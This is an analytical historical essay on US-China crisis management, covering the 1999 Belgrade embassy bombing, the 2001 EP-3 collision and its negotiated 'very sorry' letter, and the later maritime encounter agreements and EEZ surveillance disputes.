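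Before they heard any of these details, Chinese leaders met on the morning of 8 May, Beijing time, and concluded that the bombing was intentional, according to a senior PLA officer whom Wu interviewed in 2006. Wu says they assumed that "rogue elements" in the American military and intelligence services had plotted it. They could therefore believe the attack was deliberate without believing that Clinton had ordered it.

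Pickering said Clinton had no motive to order the attack, because he had defended good relations with China against critics at home and needed Chinese support at the United Nations to end the war. He also argued against a plot, saying that the errors had occurred in three separate areas and that some dated from 1997, when no one could have foreseen the bombing campaign. The argument about motive is strong against an order from the top. The argument about dates makes it very unlikely that plotters corrupted the databases, but it is weaker against the possibility that someone recognised the embassy and kept quiet. Pickering could say only that investigators had found no evidence of such a person.

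In October 1999 *The Observer* in London and *Politiken* in Copenhagen reported, citing unnamed sources, that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals. American and British officials called the story a fabrication, according to Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*, and in April 2000 a *New York Times* investigation found no evidence of a deliberate attack. The public evidence favours an accident, though much of it comes from the US government, which carried out the strike. Twenty years after the bombing, *Bombs over Belgrade*, an essay in War on the Rocks, reported that the Chinese still largely regarded it as deliberate.

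### From the bombing to the call

Swaine's study opens *Managing Sino-American Crises* (2006), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace volume. The book has two chapters on the episode, one by the Americans Kurt Campbell and Richard Weitz and one by Wu Baiyi on the Chinese side. Wu Xinbo's account of the week draws on both chapters.

On Saturday 8 May the Chinese leadership decided to let students protest. Jiang and Zhu had supported closer ties with Washington, which made it hard for them to argue for a mild response. Officials provided transport so that students would not march through the streets and attract others, such as laid-off workers with their own grievances. Paul Blackburn, an American embassy officer, recalled in an interview for the oral-history archive ADST that the embassy's security officer had told senior staff that morning to expect a demonstration in the afternoon.

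The American ambassador, James Sasser, apologised to the foreign ministry on Saturday morning. The first statement from Washington came hours later, when Cohen and Tenet (1999), in *U.S. Deeply Regrets Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, called the bombing an error and said that they "deeply regret" the casualties. Chinese officials considered this insufficient because an apology in Chinese is more formal than regret and implies accepting responsibility. Clinton told reporters that the bombing was a "tragic mistake", but added that the air strikes must continue and that it was the Yugoslav leader Slobodan Milošević whose policies were "barbaric". That evening, Albright took the Chinese embassy a letter that apologised but also accused China of taking Milošević's side.

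By Sunday the protests had grown beyond what the leadership expected. In Beijing a crowd threw rocks at the American embassy and trapped Sasser and others inside. In Chengdu protesters burned the consul general's residence. The leadership met again that afternoon. Vice President Hu Jintao went on television to endorse the protests and ask people to stay within the law, and more police went to guard the missions of NATO countries. The leaders also postponed high-level military contacts and arms control talks, and suspended the human rights dialogue.

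Clinton wrote to Jiang that day offering his "apologies and sincere condolences" and tried to reach him on the hotline, but Chinese officials declined to arrange the call. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999), Clinton wanted to tell Jiang that the bombing was a mistake and ask for help in restraining the crowds. Jiang did speak by hotline to Russian President Boris Yeltsin on Monday.

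The crisis began to ease on Monday. Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan gave Sasser four demands: an open and official apology, a full investigation, prompt publication of its results, and severe punishment of those responsible. In Washington, Clinton said publicly, "I apologize, I regret this." Security forces in Beijing began letting only groups with written permission join the protest at the embassy. On Tuesday, Chinese media finally broadcast the American apologies. The protests were over by Wednesday, when the victims' ashes were returned to China. American missions there lowered their flags to half-mast. On Thursday, Clinton signed the Chinese embassy's book of condolences.

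Jiang took the call on Friday 14 May, five days after Clinton first tried to reach him. Clinton expressed regret, promised a full investigation and said he would send an envoy to report the results. Jiang told him the attack had seriously infringed Chinese sovereignty.

### Why the hotline did not shorten the crisis

Stanley Roth, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, complained to Congress later that month of an "inexplicable delay" before Jiang was willing to take the call. In his testimony, which appears in the USC US-China Institute's *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing* (1999), he also criticised China for failing to protect American diplomats for several days and for delaying news of the apologies.

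Swaine suggests that Chinese leaders may need a consensus before responding to Washington, and may fear misunderstandings on a line without agreed procedures. Both problems could have contributed, but Jiang's talk with Yeltsin suggests that he could use a hotline when he wanted to. Wagener (2000), in *Die Bombardierung der chinesischen Botschaft in Belgrad*, argues that the leadership also saw the bombing as a political opportunity. Roth warned that anyone hoping for American concessions on trade or human rights would be disappointed.

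The order of events supports a simpler explanation, that Beijing wanted a public apology and a promise to investigate before its president would talk. Had Jiang taken the call on Sunday, he would have had to respond at once to an explanation his colleagues did not believe, with crowds still outside the embassy. By Friday he could take it as the recipient of an apology. The call was more a sign that the crisis was easing than a cause of it. Wu likewise thinks that Clinton's gestures during the week made the conversation possible.

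An earlier call would probably have changed little. By Sunday Sasser, Cohen, Tenet, Albright and Clinton had all said that the bombing was a mistake, so Chinese leaders already knew the American explanation but doubted it. A call might have brought police to the US embassy sooner, although Beijing strengthened security there on Sunday without one.

Wu puts some of the blame on Washington, arguing that the Chinese reaction might have been very different if Clinton had promptly apologised and promised an investigation, punishment and compensation. Campbell and Weitz, whom he quotes, think White House officials probably underestimated how intensely China would react. A better apology might well have calmed the protesters, but it would have done less to persuade leaders who had decided on the first morning that the attack was intentional. Wu also criticises Beijing for reaching that conclusion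 too quickly.

### The settlement

In June 1999 Pickering offered *ex gratia* payments, made without admitting legal liability, to the injured and the families of the dead. In August the United States agreed to pay them $4.5 million. In December it agreed to pay $28 million for the damage to the embassy, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage protesters had done to American missions. China's demand for punishment took longer to deal with. When Tenet testified in July, he was still working out which individuals were responsible.

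The two militaries also took more than eight months to agree to resume contacts. In January 2000 they agreed on a programme of visits and other contacts for the year, and American officials planned to resume the maritime discussions, according to DVIDS, a US military news service. The first MMCA meeting had been due less than a year before the bombing. By contrast, American and Soviet officers held their yearly INCSEA review in 1980 despite the invasion of Afghanistan.

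## The EP-3 collision of 2001

By the spring of 2000 the two militaries were discussing safety at sea again. At a meeting in Honolulu that May, PLA officers complained that American reconnaissance planes were flying too close to China's coast and might cause trouble. According to Wu, the Americans replied that the planes were in international airspace and that they did not intend to change the flights. Eleven months later one of those planes collided with a Chinese fighter off Hainan. The fighter pilot died, the American plane landed at a Chinese base, and China held its crew of 24 for eleven days.

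### Closer flights and closer intercepts

American aircraft had collected intelligence along China's coast for five decades, and Chinese fighters often monitored them. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) describes an intercept in April 2000 in which two fighters stayed several kilometres from an American plane. The Pentagon called the encounter "not at all unusual".

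In the second half of 2000 the Americans increased their flights to four or five a week, about 50 miles (80 kilometres) off the coast. An American analyst told Wu that the end of the Kosovo campaign had freed aircraft for this. In December, Chinese pilots began flying much closer to the American planes. Donald Rumsfeld, who became defence secretary in January 2001, later counted 44 intercepts since December, six of them within 30 feet (9 metres) and two within 10 feet (3 metres). Some pilots overtook a plane by passing underneath, then pulled up sharply in front of it, so that the turbulence shook the crew.

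The close intercepts took place south of China but not east of it, which suggested that they came from the naval air unit on Hainan rather than a general order from Beijing. American crews recognized one of the unit's pilots, Wang Wei, and had photographed him flying beside them and holding up a piece of paper with his e-mail address. The extra American flights and the bravado of local pilots could both have led to the close intercepts. These explanations are better than one the Congressional Research Service considered, that the PLA was retaliating for the defection of a senior colonel, because the close intercepts had started before he defected.

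Washington protested formally on 28 December 2000 and again in January. In The Wire China's oral history *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), Admiral Dennis Blair, then head of US Pacific Command, recalls that a few weeks before the collision he sent the American defence attaché in Beijing to warn the PLA that somebody was going to get hurt. Blair never learned whether the warning went beyond the officers who heard it. China had also protested many times about the flights themselves. Neither government offered to change anything, though each knew what the other objected to.

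### The collision and the landing

On the morning of 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3, a large propeller plane full of listening equipment, was flying back to Okinawa in Japan. Wang and another pilot, Zhao Yu, took off from Hainan in F-8 fighters to intercept it. At 9:07, Wang's fighter and the EP-3 collided about 70 miles (113 kilometres) from the island according to the American account, or 104 kilometres according to the Chinese one.

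According to the American crew, the EP-3 was flying straight and level on autopilot. Wang made two close passes, saluting on the first and mouthing something on the second. On the third he came in too fast. Lieutenant Shane Osborn, the American pilot, says that Wang raised the fighter's nose to slow down, which made it climb into the EP-3's left wing. The outer left propeller cut the fighter in two, and the wreckage tore off the EP-3's nose.

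Zhao, giving the Chinese version, said he and Wang were flying parallel to the EP-3, about 400 metres away and at the same speed, when it "abruptly veered" towards them. He said its nose and left wing struck Wang's jet and its propeller smashed the jet's tail.

The American version is much more likely. A fighter 400 metres away could easily have avoided a slow propeller plane. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador in Beijing and a former navy pilot, pointed out to Chinese officials that a plane that turns towards another flying at the same speed will fall behind it, because the other keeps moving forward. Wang had flown dangerously close before, and Rumsfeld later showed reporters a video of it. Most of the direct evidence comes from the American crew, but Wu, a Chinese scholar, notes that Beijing stopped pressing its version once negotiations began. He also questions whether the PLA had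 given its leaders accurate information.

The EP-3 rolled over and fell thousands of feet before Osborn regained control. He headed for the nearest airfield, the Chinese naval base at Lingshui on Hainan, where Wang had taken off that morning. The crew destroyed secret equipment, threw code books out of a hatch and called for help on the emergency frequency, but heard no answer. They landed at 9:33, and armed soldiers surrounded the plane. Osborn says that the second Chinese pilot had asked for permission to shoot them down and that his superiors refused, though he does not explain how he knows. The crew's survival helped keep the episode from growing beyond a near crisis. Osborn thinks that if they had died, Americans might have believed China had shot them down.

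Chinese ships and aircraft searched for Wang for two weeks. On 14 April the navy's party leadership concluded that he could not be alive and declared him a revolutionary martyr.

### The unanswered calls

Prueher learned of the collision that Sunday morning and tried to reach the foreign ministry, but officials there would not take the embassy's calls. Blair's command heard nothing from the Chinese either. A State Department official recalls in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) that the first concern in Washington was the condition of the crew, which could not be learned without some direct contact with Beijing. At about nine in the evening, twelve hours after the collision, the ministry summoned Prueher. Zhou Wenzhong, an assistant foreign minister, told him that the crew were safe but refused him access to them.

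The silence had several causes. Wu mentions that it was a weekend, that Chinese leaders were out of Beijing planting trees, and that they needed time to gather information and agree on a position. Blair later learned at a seminar in Beijing that officials on Hainan had sent the capital five different reports, including ones from the navy, the army, the party and the provincial governor. Chinese participants confirmed that officials had not worked out what to do. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026), Ted Gong, an American consular officer sent to Hainan, remembers his Chinese counterparts telling him that they had no telephone line to Beijing.

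Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counsellor, found the silence "eerily similar" to the one after the Belgrade bombing. It did more harm this time because China was holding 24 Americans and only Chinese officials could say how they were. General Neal Sealock, the defence attaché, first saw them around midnight on 3 April. The consular convention between the two countries allowed four days to report a detention and two more to arrange a visit, so the visit was roughly within the limits, but Washington had expected much faster access.

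Higher-level calls also failed. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said afterwards that Chinese officials were sometimes hard to reach by phone when a serious problem came up. Dennis Wilder, then head of China analysis in the CIA's intelligence directorate, recalls that neither Jiang Zemin nor his foreign and defence ministers would come to the phone. Wu argues that President George W. Bush should have contacted Jiang privately instead of making demands in public. If Wilder is right, Bush may not have had that option in the first days.

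### Public demands

With no private contact, both governments turned to the press. At 3 p.m. Beijing time, Pacific Command published a statement on its website asking China to respect the integrity of the aircraft, speed up any repairs and return the plane and crew immediately. China's foreign ministry gave its version that night and blamed the EP-3. Blair then held a briefing in Hawaii, 18 hours after the landing. According to the transcript in Scoop's *US Navy Admiral Describes Aircraft Incident* (2001), he complained that the crew had still not been able to contact their unit or families, and said the United States would have acted differently if a Chinese plane had come down in Hawaii.

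In *Remarks on the United States Navy Surveillance Aircraft Incident* on 2 April, Bush (2001) described the flight as routine, said he was "troubled" by China's slow response, and demanded access to the crew and the return of the plane without further tampering. The Pentagon had ordered three destroyers on their way home from the Persian Gulf region to move closer to Hainan. This reminded Chinese officials of the gunboats of the nineteenth century, as the carriers had in 1996. Blair reportedly proposed sending an aircraft carrier as well, but the White House refused and withdrew the destroyers on 3 April.

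Jiang said publicly that day that the United States bore full responsibility, must apologise and must stop all surveillance flights along China's coast. Wu blames Bush for this hardening, because Bush's public statement forced Jiang to reply. The criticism is fair for the demand to stop the flights, but Zhou had already demanded an apology on 2 April, hours before Bush spoke.

### Six drafts of a letter

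Both governments became more flexible on 4 April. Bush had put the State Department in charge of the negotiations. Secretary of State Colin Powell now publicly expressed regret for the loss of the Chinese pilot and wrote to Vice Premier Qian Qichen to suggest a way to end the standoff. Jiang left for a long-planned tour of Latin America, which Wilder took as a sign that Jiang did not want a crisis. In Beijing, Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan repeated the full list of demands to Prueher but made clear that an apology would be enough for the crew's release.

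Prueher had spent two days arguing about who had hit whom. Kenneth Lieberthal, an American China specialist who happened to be in Beijing, advised him that the Chinese would never admit fault. With Powell's approval, Prueher stopped discussing blame and referred only to "a collision". On 5 April he and Zhou worked out a plan in five steps:

1. The Chinese press would publish Powell's words of regret.
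2. Prueher would send an official letter.
3. China would release the crew.
4. The two sides would meet to discuss how to prevent accidents.
5. China would return the plane.

This order meant that the crew could go home before anyone had settled the cause of the collision or the future of the flights.

The letter went through six drafts. Tang (2009), in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*, describes the first as expressing only "concern" for the pilot. In the second, the Americans offered regret to Wang's family and comrades but said they could not apologise for an accident. Prueher's side presented the third, on the evening of 6 April, as final and approved by Bush, but China rejected it. In the fourth, the Americans asked China to let the plane leave by 7 May. Chinese officials returned that draft because they would not accept conditions. In the fifth,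 on 8 April, the Americans removed the deadline and offered the words "very sorry". The sixth draft contained only small changes.

Jiang had meanwhile hinted that he would settle for less than a formal apology. In Chile he said that people who bump into each other in the street normally say "excuse me". Wilder says his office told Bush how it interpreted the remark. Powell went on television on 8 April to prepare Americans for the compromise. He said he was sorry about the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing, but that this could not be seen as "an apology, accepting responsibility".

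When Prueher suspected that the foreign ministry was not passing on his views accurately, he conveyed them through two men close to Jiang, a bank president and a senior party official, whom he had made a point of meeting before the crisis.

### "Very sorry" and *qianyi*

Prueher delivered the letter on the afternoon of 11 April. The two sides had agreed only on the English text. The Chinese foreign ministry made its own translation, and Tang asked experienced linguists to polish it. They advised him that "sorry", used between governments, certainly expressed an apology.

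| Subject | Prueher's English letter | Beijing's rendering or interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Wei's death | "Very sorry" for the loss, with "sincere regret" over the missing pilot and plane | *Shenke qianyi*, which can mean deep regret or deep apology |
| The landing | "Very sorry" that the plane entered Chinese airspace and landed without "verbal clearance" | *Shenke qianyi* again, for an unauthorised intrusion |
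| The collision | No admission of fault | An American apology for the collision |
| Surveillance flights | An acknowledgement that China intended to raise them at a meeting | A renewed demand that the flights stop |

China had demanded *daoqian*, the formal term for an apology. *Qianyi* shares its root, *qian*, but expresses an apologetic feeling without necessarily admitting guilt. A Chinese reader could easily take it as an apology, while an American reader could take "very sorry" as condolence. Similarly, the phrase "verbal clearance" let Washington maintain that a plane in distress has a right to land, and that the EP-3's crew had asked for permission but heard no reply.

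Having Ambassador Prueher sign the letter also helped, because it meant that neither Bush nor Powell had put his own name to the word "sorry". Prueher recalls Powell joking that they could blame "that stupid ambassador".

Tang accepted the letter as an apology and announced that China would release the crew on humanitarian grounds. Bush expressed sorrow for the pilot's death but admitted no fault. The crew flew out on 12 April. Each government could tell its public that it had kept to its principles without accepting the other's translation of the letter.

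Beijing also made the compromise easier by containing public anger. After the violent protests of 1999, the authorities stopped students from demonstrating, and censors removed online calls for attacks on American missions. The US administration avoided the word "hostages", and the White House asked Rumsfeld to say little until the crew were home. Swaine judges that both sides pursued limited aims and held back at important moments.

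### The plane, the bill and the flights

The ambiguous wording had secured the crew's release, but American and Chinese delegations met in Beijing on 18 and 19 April without agreeing on the plane's return. The Pentagon had suggested the MMCA, the 1998 maritime agreement, as a basis for discussing the collision. China refused and ruled out a meeting between the two militaries. China's foreign ministry led the talks, although the American delegation came from the Pentagon.

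American technicians inspected the EP-3 in early May. On 7 May, just over five weeks after the collision, the US Air Force sent another reconnaissance plane along the coast, and Chinese fighters went up to follow it. Blair later recalled a pause of a couple of months, but it was shorter. He had never intended to end the flights, because he wanted the intelligence and did not want China to drive American planes away.

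The Pentagon judged that mechanics could repair the EP-3 and fly it home. Tang writes that this was too much to ask once the Americans had resumed surveillance, and that letting the plane leave intact would have suggested that nothing had happened. Prueher says Chinese officials had privately promised that the plane could fly out at the end of May, then changed their minds when an envoy from Rumsfeld tried to dictate terms. The two explanations are compatible, though Prueher names no second witness to the promise. In June and early July a team from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, cut the plane up and flew it out in a Russian cargo aircraft. The contract cost up to $5.8 million.

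On 30 June China billed the United States about $1 million, including the cost of holding the crew. The Pentagon calculated its own figure and in August sent $34,567, which it called non-negotiable. China rejected the payment as "unacceptable".

### A way to settle incidents, but no rule to prevent them

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace volume on Sino-American crises has an American chapter on the collision by Blair and David Bonfili and a Chinese one by Zhang Tuosheng. Wu draws on both. The chapters differ most in how they explain the first three days. Blair and Bonfili explain Pacific Command's early statement by noting that it was the middle of the night in Washington, officials did not have all the facts, and the government had not yet agreed on a policy. Zhang writes that Chinese leaders were responding to what they saw as a poor American attitude. After Jiang's statement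 of 3 April, according to Zhang, they decided to defend China's sovereignty and dignity while seeking an early solution. They would release the crew in return for an apology, then deal with the plane, then demand compensation and an end to the flights.

The two accounts are fairly consistent. American commanders spoke early because nobody in Beijing would talk to them, and Chinese leaders, who were still deciding on their own demands, took the American ones as arrogance. Both governments believed the collision was an accident. Blair assured Rumsfeld that Wang had not been carrying out an order, and a senior Chinese diplomat told Wu that China's leaders had concluded it was not deliberate. In 1999 those leaders had assumed that the embassy bombing was deliberate, which made that crisis much harder to settle.

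The claim that the episode taught the two sides how to settle incidents is therefore partly right. Negotiators learned that they could leave blame aside, deal with people before equipment, and choose words that each government could translate as it liked. Blair adds that Chinese officials at the later seminar proudly presented a new system for managing crises. But much of the settlement depended on particular people and circumstances. Prueher knew Jiang personally and could draw on his own experience as a pilot when arguing about flying. China also wanted to join the World Trade Organization and host the 2008 Olympics. The two governments wrote no procedure for the next collision, and the telephone had been no more useful in the first days than in 1999.

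The claim that the two governments gained no rule to prevent incidents is stronger. Washington and Moscow had promised in 1972 that their pilots would approach each other with great caution, and their 1989 agreement covered forces that entered the other's territory in distress. Washington and Beijing had no such agreement to cover the collision or the landing. Under American guidance, intercepting pilots were to stay at least 500 feet (150 metres) away, but China had not agreed to it. When Tang accepted the letter, he accused the United States of violating a "common understanding" of 5 May 2000 on avoiding crises at sea. He gave no details, but the Americans had refused to change their flights at the Honolulu meeting that month. If he meant those talks, the two governments disagreed even on whether they had accepted a limit.

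To prevent another collision, Blair wanted Chinese pilots to keep their distance, while Beijing wanted the United States to stop surveillance flights in China's exclusive economic zone, the sea out to 200 nautical miles where China controls the resources. The two sides could not resolve this difference at their April meeting.

Blair offers the best evidence for some kind of tacit rule. He says Chinese pilots were much more disciplined as soon as the flights resumed, and he believes Beijing had realised that a reckless junior pilot could put the whole government under pressure. He had also made it known that American fighters would be nearby, so the pilots' restraint might have reflected tighter control from above, fear of the escorts, or both. Neither would amount to a tacit rule, because the Americans had accepted no limit on where or how often they flew, and Chinese commanders had little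 reason to restrain their pilots for Washington's sake.

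## Written rules for ships and aircraft, 2002 to 2018

In the years after the EP-3 collision, Washington and Beijing adopted several sets of rules about distances, signals and radio calls. They never agreed whether American surveillance ships and aircraft had a right to operate off China's coast.

### Surveillance in the exclusive economic zone

Both governments base their legal arguments on the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. China has joined the convention, and the United States follows most of it as customary law without having joined. A coastal state has broad authority in its territorial sea, the first 12 nautical miles from the coast, and narrower rights in the exclusive economic zone beyond.

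Washington, like most other governments, holds that a coastal state may regulate economic activity in its exclusive economic zone but not foreign military activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Maritime Territorial and Exclusive Economic Zone (EEZ) Disputes Involving China* (2015). In support, Pedrozo argues that Article 56 of the convention gives the coastal state rights over resources, the environment and marine scientific research, while other states keep the freedoms they have on the high seas. His strongest argument is that Article 19 forbids a ship passing through the territorial sea to collect intelligence against the coastal state, but the articles on the economic zone contain no such ban, which suggests that the drafters did not want one. Tommy Koh, president of the conference that produced the convention, recalled a general understanding that it would permit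 military activities in the zone.

Beijing relies on the clauses that reserve the seas for peaceful purposes. It regards reconnaissance near its coast as a hostile act that harms its security and sovereign rights. Pedrozo answers that Article 19 lists intelligence gathering separately from the threat or use of force, so gathering intelligence does not amount to threatening or using force. He also cites a 1960 Security Council vote that rejected a Soviet attempt to condemn the flight of an American U-2 spy plane as aggression. The vote is poor evidence, because the U-2 was deep inside Soviet airspace, where it plainly needed permission.

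China's strongest argument is that the convention does not expressly allow foreign military activities in the zone. Koh himself conceded that the text does not clearly settle the question. Valencia, in *Not an Impeccable Argument*, objects to American lawyers' heavy reliance on the convention, which he describes as a package of bargains between maritime powers and developing countries. The United States never accepted the package, so it is badly placed to insist on the parts it likes. Washington can reply that customary law gives it the same freedoms.

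The American reading fits the text better, and China's own conduct has weakened the Chinese one. The American Foreign Policy Council points out that China ran surveillance in Japan's zone throughout the years it protested American operations, and later began operating in the American zone. According to the International Crisis Group, about two dozen governments share China's legal view, but Chinese experts now stress security and politics more than law. They note that Chinese law does not explicitly forbid foreign military activity in the zone. This makes the dispute harder to settle, since Chinese officials could accept that a flight is lawful and still want it to stop.

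### From frigates to fishing boats

On 23 March 2001, nine days before the EP-3 collision, a Chinese frigate ordered the American survey ship USNS *Bowditch* out of China's exclusive economic zone in the Yellow Sea. Pedrozo describes how China later changed both its legal arguments and the vessels it sent. In a 2002 law, China claimed control over all surveying in waters under its jurisdiction, and ships of the State Oceanographic Administration began to confront American survey vessels. In 2006 and 2007 Beijing began citing its environmental and resource rights, and fisheries patrol boats took over. Neither the Administration nor the fisheries patrol reported to the defence ministry. By 2009 civilian boats were doing the most dangerous work.

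The best-documented case is the USNS *Impeccable*, an unarmed, civilian-crewed ship that towed sonar equipment to listen underwater. A case study by CSIS, a Washington research institute, suggests that the ship was doing surveys related to a Chinese submarine base on Hainan. *Chinese Vessels Shadow, Harass Unarmed U.S. Survey Ship* (Garamone, 2009) gives the Pentagon's account of the days before the main incident. On 5 March 2009 a Chinese frigate crossed the *Impeccable*'s bow at about 100 yards (90 metres). Aircraft then flew low over the ship, and on 7 March a Chinese vessel told it by radio to leave or "suffer the consequences".

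On 8 March, five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable* about 75 miles (120 kilometres) south of Hainan. They were a navy intelligence ship, a fisheries patrol vessel, a marine surveillance cutter and two trawlers. A regional fisheries chief directed the operation. One trawler crossed the *Impeccable*'s wake to try to run over its sonar equipment, which fishermen then tried to hook with long poles. When two of the vessels came within 50 feet (15 metres), the Americans sprayed one of them with fire hoses. The Chinese crew stripped to their underwear and came within 25 feet (8 metres). The American captain radioed that he was leaving and asked for a clear path, but the trawlers stopped in front of him and dropped pieces of wood in the water. He had to make an emergency stop before the Chinese let him go.

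The Pentagon called the manoeuvres unprofessional and said they violated China's duty to respect the safety of other ships. Chinese officials did not dispute the details. FreightWaves' *U.S. Defense Department says China harassed Navy ships* reports that Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry spokesman, complained that the ship had been operating "without China's permission" and demanded that Washington stop such activities. China's defence ministry described the Chinese operation as normal law enforcement.

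Washington sent a destroyer, the USS *Chung-Hoon*, to escort the *Impeccable* when it returned to the same waters. On 20 March Chinese state media announced that the military was ready to end the standoff. The escort may have helped to end that confrontation, but the harassment continued. In May two Chinese fishing vessels came within 90 feet (27 metres) of a sister ship, the USNS *Victorious*, in the Yellow Sea.

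CSIS considers the operation premeditated, and the coordination between several agencies supports this view. CSIS also suggests that Beijing may have been testing the new president, Barack Obama, and compares the timing to the EP-3 incident, which came soon after George W. Bush took office. The comparison is weak because Chinese pilots had begun their close intercepts in December 2000, before Bush was president. Evan Medeiros, who handled China policy at the White House after the *Impeccable* incident, said officials there were unsure whether President Hu Jintao was testing them.

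American officials said that in December 2013 a Chinese warship cut across the bow of the cruiser USS *Cowpens* with 100 yards to spare, forcing it to manoeuvre sharply, according to Stars and Stripes' *Agreement signed on guidelines for unplanned maritime encounters* (2014). The *Cowpens* had been watching China's first aircraft carrier in the South China Sea. China's defence ministry said its ship had been on a normal patrol and had handled the encounter properly.

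### The agreements of 2008 to 2015

The two militaries adopted five arrangements in these years, including one that they shared with other navies.

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | What it provides | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Telephone Link, 2008 | The two defence ministries | A line for urgent calls | Any guarantee of a quick answer |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | Ships and aircraft of 21 navies | Standard signals, phrases and basic manoeuvres | Coast guards and militia |
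| Memorandum on notification, 2014 | The two defence ministries | Notice of major military activities, including exercises | A system for announcing missile launches, which was left for later |
| Memorandum on encounters, 2014 | Naval ships and military aircraft | Safe distances, active communication, no reckless manoeuvres or simulated attacks | Coast guards, militia and territorial seas |
| Annex on aircraft, 2015 | Military aircraft | Safe separation and clear radio contact | A fixed minimum distance |

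The Defense Telephone Link gave the defence ministries a direct line, which they had lacked in 2001. Like the presidents' line, it worked only if the other side took the call. In 2015 the two sides agreed on formal rules for using the line, which were meant to speed up top-level communication, according to the shipping news site Marine Link. In 2022 the International Crisis Group still recommended shorter notification and response times.

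The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) took longer. Naval officers had worked on it since 1999, and the members of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular meeting of naval chiefs, adopted it in Qingdao, China, in April 2014. gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* describes a draft as a handbook for ships and aircraft that meet unexpectedly. The draft told crews when to fire green, yellow or red flares and listed English terms for them to use. The code helps captains who share no language explain what they are doing. It has no legal force, and the article reports that China wanted to keep it separate from territorial disputes.

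Another intercept made talks on a bilateral agreement more urgent. Pedrozo's *Military Activities in the Exclusive Economic Zone* (2014) reports that on 19 August 2014 a Chinese fighter dangerously intercepted an American P-8 patrol plane 135 miles (217 kilometres) east of Hainan. Washington wanted assurances about future encounters. American and Chinese working groups then negotiated for eight weeks and held five week-long meetings, according to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, an article on managing risk in maritime East Asia. Xi Jinping had suggested exploring such measures to Obama in 2013, the year Xi became China's president.

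China had long opposed an agreement on military encounters because it implied a relationship as hostile as the one between Washington and Moscow. U.S. Pacific Command, citing a newspaper report, says this changed when both sides recognised that they could not reconcile their legal views but also could not let accidents derail the relationship. China signed the agreement although, according to Lincoln Daily News, its officials had objected to American spy flights during the talks and the Americans had told them the flights would continue.

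The preamble of the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) leaves the legal dispute open. In it, the two sides recognise that China is a party to the Law of the Sea convention and that the United States observes the customary law that the convention reflects. The rules set out how crews should behave when they meet, whether or not either government thinks the other's operation is lawful. The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) called the agreement a step forward but said it was unlikely to prevent some future incidents because it did not resolve the basic disagreement.

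The memorandum would have covered the Chinese warship that crossed in front of the *Cowpens*. In the *Impeccable* incident, it would have covered the Chinese navy ship, which mostly watched, but not the trawlers. It also leaves crews to judge a "safe distance" based on visibility, traffic and hazards. INCSEA was similarly vague, but officers could settle disputes over distance at its yearly reviews.

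The annex on aircraft came last. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015) records that the two sides signed the annex on 15 and 18 September 2015 in Beijing and Washington. Under it, crews are to avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", although The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents* found no evidence that insults had played a part in recent encounters. Under a more important clause, pilots are to follow international safety procedures only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". A pilot ordered to drive away a reconnaissance plane could claim that his mission left him no safer option.

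### How the maritime talks worked

The two militaries were supposed to review these rules in the MMCA talks, which had started slowly. China had refused to use the MMCA for the first negotiations over the EP-3, but the two sides discussed the collision at a special MMCA meeting in Guam in September 2001 and at a working group in Beijing that December. They then met in most years.

American delegates wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft could manoeuvre more safely around each other, while Chinese delegates wanted to discuss why American forces were operating near China at all and said the encounters should stop. Zhou Bo, a fellow of the PLA Academy of Military Science, calls this a "Catch-22" in the South China Morning Post's *US and China should learn from the Cold War*.

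In 2005 the two sides created a separate dialogue on policy, which became the Defense Policy Coordination Talks the following year, so that the MMCA could concentrate on safety. But arguments about the agenda continued to take up MMCA meetings. The International Crisis Group, which interviewed participants and experts on both sides, reports little progress on what a safe encounter should look like. After the *Impeccable* incident the two governments agreed to hold a special meeting to reinvigorate the talks, but the same arguments resurfaced. In December 2020 the PLA did not attend a scheduled meeting. The American commander in the region said this showed that China did not honour its agreements, while a Chinese analyst said that Washington had refused all of China's requests beforehand. The talks resumed in December 2021.

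An article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that American and Chinese delegations will keep talking past each other until they agree on the status of the waters. This may be too pessimistic, since the two countries wrote the 2014 rules without such an agreement. But the MMCA required consensus on the agenda, so either side could turn a meeting about manoeuvres into an argument about what to discuss. The American and Soviet navies could discuss individual incidents more easily because each broadly accepted the other's right to sail the high seas.

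### Whether to copy INCSEA

Several officers and scholars wanted Washington and Beijing to sign their own version of INCSEA. Admiral Timothy Keating suggested it in 2007, before he took over Pacific Command, and retired Rear Admiral Eric McVadon repeated the call after the *Impeccable* incident. Pedrozo's 2012 article makes the fullest case against such an agreement.

He argues that an agreement would treat the PLA Navy as the US Navy's equal, which it was not, and might help it win a larger share of China's defence budget. When he wrote, China had no aircraft carrier in service and the United States had eleven. He also expects China to use the negotiations to demand a minimum distance between American forces and its territory, then press for fewer flights and eventually none. Soviet negotiators had sought fixed distances between ships and aircraft in the INCSEA talks, and the Americans had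 refused. A navy-to-navy agreement would not cover the fisheries boats and trawlers that were causing most of the trouble. He thinks the international collision regulations are enough. Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, made the same point in 2011 when he said of a separate agreement with China, "We have one. It is called the rules of the road."

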